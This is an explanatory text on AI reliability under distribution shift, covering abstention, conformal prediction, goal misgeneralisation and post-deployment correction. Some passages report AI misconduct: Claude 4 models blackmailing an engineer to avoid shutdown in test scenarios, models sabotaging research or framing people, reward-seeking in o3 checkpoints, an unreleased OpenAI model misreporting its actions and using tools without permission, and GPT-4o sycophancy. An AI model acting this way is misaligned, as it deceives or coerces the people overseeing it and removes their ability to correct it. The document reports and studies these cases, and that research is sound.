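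| Coverage | Images answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |

Withholding the least certain fifth of the answers removes 610 of the 708 errors, but also 1,390 correct answers, which someone else then has to supply.

Abstention lowers the error rate only if errors are concentrated among the uncertain answers. The same model might make 1,500 errors per 10,000 images at a new site. If entropy still separated correct answers from errors as well as before, about 208 of those errors would be among the 8,000 most confident answers, an error rate of 2.6%. If confidence became unrelated to correctness, 1,200 would be, and the rate would be 15%, the same as without abstention. A spurious feature could also make the model most confident where it is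 wrong. If 1,400 of the errors were among the 8,000 most confident answers, the rate would be 17.5%, higher than without abstention.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found this kind of deterioration in experiments with artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images and with tumour slides from a new hospital. As the shift grew, selective classifiers fell further short of what a perfect ranking of the same answers would achieve, and they began to give wrong answers with high confidence.

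Combining confidence with a measure of distance from the training data can catch fewer errors than using confidence alone. In *ShiftGuard*, a score that included distance let through 171 errors at 80% coverage on ordinary test images, compared with 98 for entropy alone. Distance can mislead because unusual images are often easy to classify and typical ones can be hard.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The procedure works with any model:

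1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on, the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. To miss the correct answer at most a share α of the time, sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at most q.

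With 99 calibration photographs and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. For a retinal photograph given 95% for "refer" and 5% for "do not refer", the set contains only "refer". If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the set contains both answers, and the clinic can send the photograph to a specialist.

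The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This is true even if the model is bad, because a bad model produces larger sets.

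The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients are ill, a system could miss the correct answer for all of them and still reach 90% by including the correct answer for 94.7% of the healthy patients. The miss rate among patients who get a single answer can also exceed 10%. If half of all patients get both answers, up to 20% of the single answers could be wrong.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives the example of the share of true labels that a prediction set omits. This loss would suit a scan that may show several diseases.

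A new camera breaks exchangeability, because its photographs always arrive after the calibration set. Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by

w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_train(x)

If patients over sixty are twice as common at the new clinic, their examples count double. The method requires these ratios, which developers usually have to estimate, and it cannot help with kinds of photographs that never occur in the calibration data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which develops similar guarantees for selective prediction, also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same and that the ratios (w) have an upper limit. It counts a policy as a failure if it rejects every input, since such a policy could otherwise meet the guarantee by never making a prediction.

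Adaptive versions drop the assumptions about the shift and instead learn from mistakes. After each case they update the permitted miss rate:

α_next = α_now + γ × (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last set omitted the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, about a dozen misses in a row make every set include all the answers. Over a long run the miss rate approaches α, whatever happens to the data. But somebody must supply the correct answer soon after each case, and the patients in that first dozen get no protection.

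A valid guarantee may also be of little use under a large shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that prediction intervals can become too wide to inform a decision, and that the system then needs a way to abstain.

### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

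Kalai and colleagues' explanation is partly statistical. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to answer at least 20% of birthday questions wrongly. They also point to grading. When answers are marked only right or wrong, "I don't know" scores 0 and a guess that is correct with probability p scores p on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this marking and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

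They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would score −1 on average by answering and should abstain.

The arithmetic is correct, so a developer who trains a model for the highest benchmark scores is training it to guess. How much this contributes to the overconfidence of actual models is an empirical question. The proposal also works only if the model estimates p accurately, and a model can misjudge p on unfamiliar questions.

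### Detectors that read a model's activations

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer is correct, instead of asking the model how sure it is. The probe's input is the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed earlier work on probes and found conflicting claims about their robustness. By their count, 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, and no two papers used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets.

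They then trained more than 2,000 probes of their own, using training data that was progressively less like the test data. To score each probe, they discarded the least certain answers step by step and checked the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, on questions with short answers.

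| Training data for the probe | Simple probe, middle layer | Two-layer attention probe | Probability of the answer, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

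The two probes were equally good on familiar data, so an ordinary test could not have shown which would perform better under a shift. Under every shift, the language model's probability for its own answer was a better guide than either probe. Using this probability requires no further training, so the change of training data cannot affect it. On longer answers, however, it was no better than chance, and the simple probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less.

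A combined method relies more on the answer's probability as inputs get further from the probe's training data. It scored between 0.57 and 0.66 in all five conditions for short answers but did not help with long ones. The probes judged answers only from language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The simple probe also kept more of its accuracy under shift when a stronger language model graded the answers for correctness. The low scores are therefore more a reason for caution about how researchers test probes than a measurement of what probes on the largest models can do.

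### Adapting instead of abstaining

Test-time adaptation is an alternative to holding back. The system adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, for example by shifting its features so that their average matches the training average. If a new camera makes every photograph darker by the same amount, this can correct for the change.

The same adjustment does harm when the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a feature averages 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the model flags values above 1. Half the training patients were ill, so the training average was 1. At a community clinic where 5% are ill, the average is 0.1, so the system adds 0.9 to every value to restore the training average. Healthy patients now average 0.9, and the share of them wrongly flagged rises from 2% to 42%, although nothing was wrong with the photographs.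 Other methods adjust the model to make its predictions more confident, which reinforces any errors it already makes confidently.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Whether to answer depends on what the alternative costs. If a wrong answer costs C_error and holding back costs C_stop, a system that is right with probability p should answer when

p > 1 − C_stop / C_error

If holding back is a tenth as harmful as an error, the system should answer when it is more than 90% sure. If holding back is half as harmful, the threshold falls to 50%. If it is just as harmful, abstaining offers no protection.

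Stopping also causes more problems when many cases need help at once. A clinic that defers 20% of 1,000 patients needs specialists to see 200 of them. If a new camera raises the rate to 60%, specialists must see 600, and the clinic may not have enough of them. A shift in conditions tends to affect every copy of a system at once, as when robotaxis stopped in the streets during a power cut.

Stopping is usually safe for a self-driving car on a quiet road, but not on a railway crossing. Designers can give the car a better fallback, such as pulling over at the next clear stretch of roadside. But the car then has to recognise a clear stretch using the same cameras and software that have just failed to interpret something else.

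## Systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong aim

Methods that make a system hold back depend on some sign of trouble, such as an unusual input or a low-confidence answer. But a system may handle new conditions skilfully, show no such sign, and still do something its designers never wanted.

In **goal misgeneralisation**, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. For example, developers might reward a hospital robot for delivering medicines to the duty nurse, who sits at the ward's front desk throughout training. On a new ward, the robot might get past every door and trolley, then leave the medicines at an empty desk while the nurse is with a patient. Getting stuck at an unfamiliar kind of door would instead be a failure of ability. Tests that count collisions and stoppages would detect the robot stuck at the door but not the delivery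 to the empty desk.

The developers rewarded the right thing, and the robot scores badly by that same standard on the new ward. If they had rewarded it for reaching the desk, the reward would be at fault, because the robot would be doing exactly what they had asked for.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pursuing the wrong aim may be more dangerous than losing ability, because a capable system can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Their argument concerns the worst case rather than the typical one, since some accidents kill people and a misdirected agent in a video game harms nobody. But the damage from a wrong aim can grow as the system becomes more capable.

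### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it reliably.

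The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In training, running right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, which can make the failure look like partial success. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

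Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that higher shares reduced it further. The size of this effect is surprising, because if an agent that ignored the coin still touched it in half of the altered levels, it would lose only 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

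A little variation in training is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As with data augmentation, developers also have to know what to vary.

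Sometimes the training does not settle what would count as an error. Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere.

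### Whether "aim" only redescribes a spurious feature

One might object that the coin's position is just a spurious feature, like the camera in the retinal example, and that talk of aims adds only psychological vocabulary. The objection is right about the cause, and Langosco and colleagues themselves compare the problem to classifiers that use unreliable features.

Describing an agent as having an aim helps predict what it will do when circumstances change again. A classifier that relies on the camera only gives a wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent made a long series of good moves towards the wrong place, adjusting them to each new set of obstacles.

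Researchers can also test which aim an agent has learned, because different aims lead to different predictions. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "move right" much better than "reach the wall".

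The test also showed that the two components used in training, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Anyone monitoring these estimates for signs of trouble would have seen high values at the end of a level even when no coin was there.

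"Move right" is such a simple aim that a list of reflexes might describe the behaviour equally well. To separate the two descriptions, Langosco and colleagues compare how well each explains a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did:

p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of η(R) × p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed rules d of η(d) × p(τ | d)

Here η is the weight of each goal or rule before anyone sees the behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the new conditions and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9% both for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location and for one that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere.

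This answers the objection in a grid world, where every accessible square is a possible goal and a computer can check them all. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to write a useful list of possible goals. Attributing an aim to a language model therefore still means judging which description best predicts its behaviour.

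Some learned aims are also awkward to describe as spurious features. In one game, an agent used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though the extra keys were no use. The agent needed keys to earn the reward, so their link to it in training was not a coincidence.

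### Which training carried over in Claude

Anthropic found a comparable failure in its Claude 4 language models. In fictional test scenarios, a model with access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model was still competent, since it had found compromising information about the engineer and worked out how to use it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. The paper suggests that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

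It is less clear than in CoinRun that the model had acquired a different aim. In one example, it justified blackmail as a way to keep serving American interests, the goal its instructions had given it. The limits that the designers wanted it to observe while pursuing a goal did not carry over to the new situation.

Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

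| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

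In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, but in the tests the model has to act. Training on these conversations still worked as well as the best direct training, using about 1/28 of the data.

The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, so it mostly made the test less useful for detecting misconduct. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows the same pattern. It had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

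The advice data worked well only when a model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below where it started, so the data's difference from the test was not enough on its own. The developers also knew which behaviour they wanted to fix and generated the conversations from a summary of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can improve behaviour in a very different setting, but weaker evidence that it prevents failures nobody has yet described.

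Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because this experiment used a different model and only the blackmail scenario. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the opposite for one of its models. Documents about misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Whether the documents showed good or bad conduct made little difference on realistic conversations and agent tasks. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they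 make it unsafe to assume that Anthropic's method will work elsewhere.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learned different values from identical fine-tuning because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Good examples alone therefore do not determine what a model learns from them.

Anthropic's view had become more guarded by the end of the year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no failure rates for this summary judgement, but it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which include both narrow and broad effects. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including AI systems attacking other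 people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers have often used a model's written reasoning to explain such conduct, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

More varied training helped in CoinRun because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. But collecting the coin still always earned the reward, so an agent that pursues coins and an agent that pursues whatever earns points would behave identically wherever the coin was placed. The corresponding worry for a language model is that it learns to do whatever its grader scores highly, instead of what its users or developers want.

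In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training with a fixed amount of computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose developers divide 10,000 training attempts evenly among a set of tasks. A habit that works on only one task can be reinforced in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 tasks, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 10,000 attempts in either case, so this strategy gains an advantage over narrow habits as the number of tasks grows. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a separate toy model, suggests that enough variety can make this strategy dominant even if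 it is very rare at the start. But a real intention to help users would also be useful across many tasks, so variety favours both over narrow habits, and something else is needed to favour the intention to help.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates what a model's grader rewards from what its users or developers want, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The result shows that reinforcement learning can push a model toward satisfying its grader, but because the run included no safety training, it does not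 show how far released models have been pushed that way.

Good behavior in ordinary tests cannot show whether a model has the intended aim, because a model that seeks reward would probably also behave well when it predicts that it will be graded. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training environments encouraged this.

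## Correcting failures after deployment

Some failures appear only once people use a system. Iterative correction is the cycle of deploying a system, observing its failures, fixing them and deploying again. The Thai screening team did this when it changed its protocol for ungradable images midway through the study.

### What the cycle requires

Suppose a retinal screening program begins to miss disease in photographs from a new camera. Somebody has to discover that patients whom the program cleared are in fact ill. Engineers then have to trace the errors to the camera, train a new version on labelled photographs from it, check that version and install it in every clinic. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the cycle depends on six conditions:

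1. Somebody notices the failure. If cleared patients never have a second examination, the clinic may not learn of its mistakes for years.
2. The failure is survivable. A patient who has gone blind gains nothing from the repair, but the screening programme continues and later patients benefit.
3. Engineers can find the cause. This is harder if the camera arrived in the same month as a new nurse and a new image format.
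4. The fix arrives before the failure does much more harm.
5. The fix does not break something else, such as accuracy on the old cameras.
6. The system does not prevent the fix. A retinal program has no means of doing so, though a more capable system might.

The harm that accumulates before a repair is roughly

cases per day × share harmed × (days to notice + days to find the cause + days to install the fix)

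If a diagnostic program checks 1,000 patients a day and wrongly clears 1% of them, it harms 10 patients a day. If it takes 60 days to notice the failure, 20 to find the cause and 10 to install the fix, the program harms 900 patients in total. Halving the installation time would spare 50 of them, and halving the time to notice would spare 300.

Faulty repairs add up in a similar way. If each repair introduces r new faults on average, and each of those needs a repair too, then removing one original fault takes

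1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

repairs. That is 2 repairs when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the work never ends.

### Why testing beforehand cannot replace it

Finding every failure before release would make the cycle unnecessary. For common failures this is realistic, but for rare ones the number of tests becomes enormous. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

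(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,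 or 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 270 million driverless miles in September 2026. That is close to 275 million, but it includes all driverless miles, while the calculation requires miles without a fatal crash. The software also changed over those miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Every correction changes the system slightly, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each update. Engineers usually treat most of the earlier record as still valid after a small update, which is reasonable but relies on an assumption about what the update did.

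Rates of more frequent events can be measured sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference too large to be due to chance. In Waymo's own analysis of June 2026, which covers 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is good evidence about everyday driving, and most of it exists only because the cars were already carrying passengers.

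Mileage is much weaker evidence about events that affect a whole fleet at once, because the 3/n bound assumes independent trials. A thousand cars driving through an ordinary day provide no trials of how the cars behave in a city-wide power cut.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions.

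The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they would occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that their plan was safe. According to the company's account in Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that replies were slow and cars stood waiting. The requests were a precaution that works well when one signal fails, but they caused delays when hundreds failed together.

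Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Three days after the power cut, it announced a software update for the whole fleet. Smart Cities Dive reports that the update gives the cars information about regional power cuts. The update should let them act more decisively and pull over safely without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025).

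The conditions for correcting this failure were close to ideal. Anyone in the street could see it, the main harm was blocked traffic, the company had records of the burst of requests, and engineers could send new software to every car. Even so, only another large power cut can fully test the repair. The repair is also specific to power cuts. A flood or a mobile network failure could also cause many cars to request help at once, and information about the electricity supply might not help then.

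### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A chatbot's failure can be much harder to notice than a car stopped in a junction. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

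The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

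The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had contributed to it. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will score well both in training and in the trial. The retinal dataset in which the diagnosis could be predicted from the camera had the same weakness.

OpenAI corrected the failure quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was convinced that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is especially useful because it doesn't require understanding the failure first. OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May, several days after the rollback,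 and still called it an early assessment.

Even so, ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so the update reached many people in a few days. The rollback could not undo any decisions people had made with the model's encouragement.

The correction was possible only because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, gives up this option because anyone can keep a copy. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed such a release to do more testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the delay by writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported.

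OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. It had previously used its deception tests mainly to track general progress.

### Faults caught before release

After laboratory tests, a company can let a small group use a system before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that some employees had been using. They encountered new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built tests from the failures, improved the model's training, began to monitor whole sequences of its actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

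Releasing a system for limited use first lets developers correct failures while mistakes do less harm, but it reveals only failures frequent enough to occur in that limited use. A failure that happens once in 1,000 uses is almost certain to appear within 10,000 uses, while one that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing. If 500 million people then each use the system once a day, the rarer failure will happen about 500 times a day.

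In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had and had not taken. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release. OpenAI turned to improving later models, and seven weeks later it published the system card for GPT-6.2, a document describing that model's safety tests.

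Catching the fault early mattered more here than it would have with GPT-4o, because a model that misreports its own actions makes failures harder to notice and trace once it is in use. The decision also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a release. The company's tests could reveal these faults because they looked for dishonesty and unauthorised actions, but they could still have missed a kind of fault that nobody had thought to measure. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection has force, because a rival with the same test results could have released the model.

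### Google Flu Trends and repairs that did not last

In 2008, researchers at Google noticed that flu-related searches rose and fell with the illness, and they built a model called Google Flu Trends to predict outbreaks from those searches. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. Several attempts to repair it failed, and Google ended the project in 2015. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this history in an article.

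Google could detect the errors in its flu forecasts because health agencies publish their own case counts. It also had years to correct them, since a wrong forecast did not immediately threaten the project. The errors seem to have been hard to correct because of their cause. According to CSET, people's search habits kept changing, partly in response to news coverage and partly because Google had changed its search product. A repair fitted to one year's habits could therefore be out of date by the next flu season. Returning to an earlier version would not have helped either, because the habits that had made it accurate were gone. Google released few details, so this explanation is likely but not established.

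### When a model changes the data it learns from

Retraining on recent data is the standard response to a changing world, and it works best when the model does not influence the changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

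Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_now)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Some problems have no stable model, as in this traffic example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. An app gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a certain road will be jammed. If the number is below one half, drivers take the road and jam it. Otherwise they avoid it and it stays clear. If the app predicts 0, the road is always jammed, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The road is then always clear, so retraining moves the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The prediction with the smallest error is one half, but retraining never produces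 it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε measure how far the distribution of the data moves when the parameters change by one unit. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss function, and let β limit how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges whenever

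ε < γ/β

If εβ/γ is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If any one of the three assumptions is dropped, retraining never settles in some cases. The loss functions of large neural networks do not in general have the required curvature, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a chatbot will settle.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what can happen when the influence is strong. Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the actual average is s + b × prediction, where s reflects the quality of the video and b the strength of the site's influence. If training also includes a penalty δ on large predictions, each round gives

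prediction_next = (s + b × prediction_now) / (1 + δ)

This settles when b is between 0 and 1 + δ. The table starts from a prediction of 6 minutes for a video with s = 6.

| Influence and penalty | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, no penalty | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12 |
| b = 1.2, no penalty | 6.0 | 13.2 | 21.8 | 32.2 | grows without limit |
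| b = 1.2, δ = 1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

A large enough penalty can make the predictions settle, however strong the positive influence is. If the influence is the same for every video, the settled predictions also rank the videos by quality. But they are not accurate. In the last row, the site predicts 7.5 minutes for a video that people watch for 6 + 1.2 × 7.5 = 15 minutes.

Even accurate predictions can hide a problem. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 4% of the time at ordinary interest rates, but the bank responds to its own forecast by charging them more, which adds half of the predicted rate to their default rate. With retraining, the forecast settles at 8%, because 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%. The forecast is then exactly right, and a team that monitors accuracy will find nothing to correct, although the higher interest rates cause half of the defaults. To discover this, the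 bank would have to charge some of these borrowers the ordinary rate and compare default rates.

### Where continual correction is a reasonable plan

CSET's article gives policymakers the rule of thumb that machine learning suits settings where new data continually arrive for updating the model and no single decision is high-stakes. Its examples are speech recognition, translation and web search, where a slightly outdated model does little damage before the next update. The new data help developers notice and repair failures, which are survivable because no single decision is high-stakes.

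The article also describes a case in which damage happened too quickly for any repair to prevent it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The US stock market lost $136 billion in value, apparently in part because automated programs treated the message as reliable. Prices recovered three minutes later, but a software update would have come too late for anyone who had sold in between.

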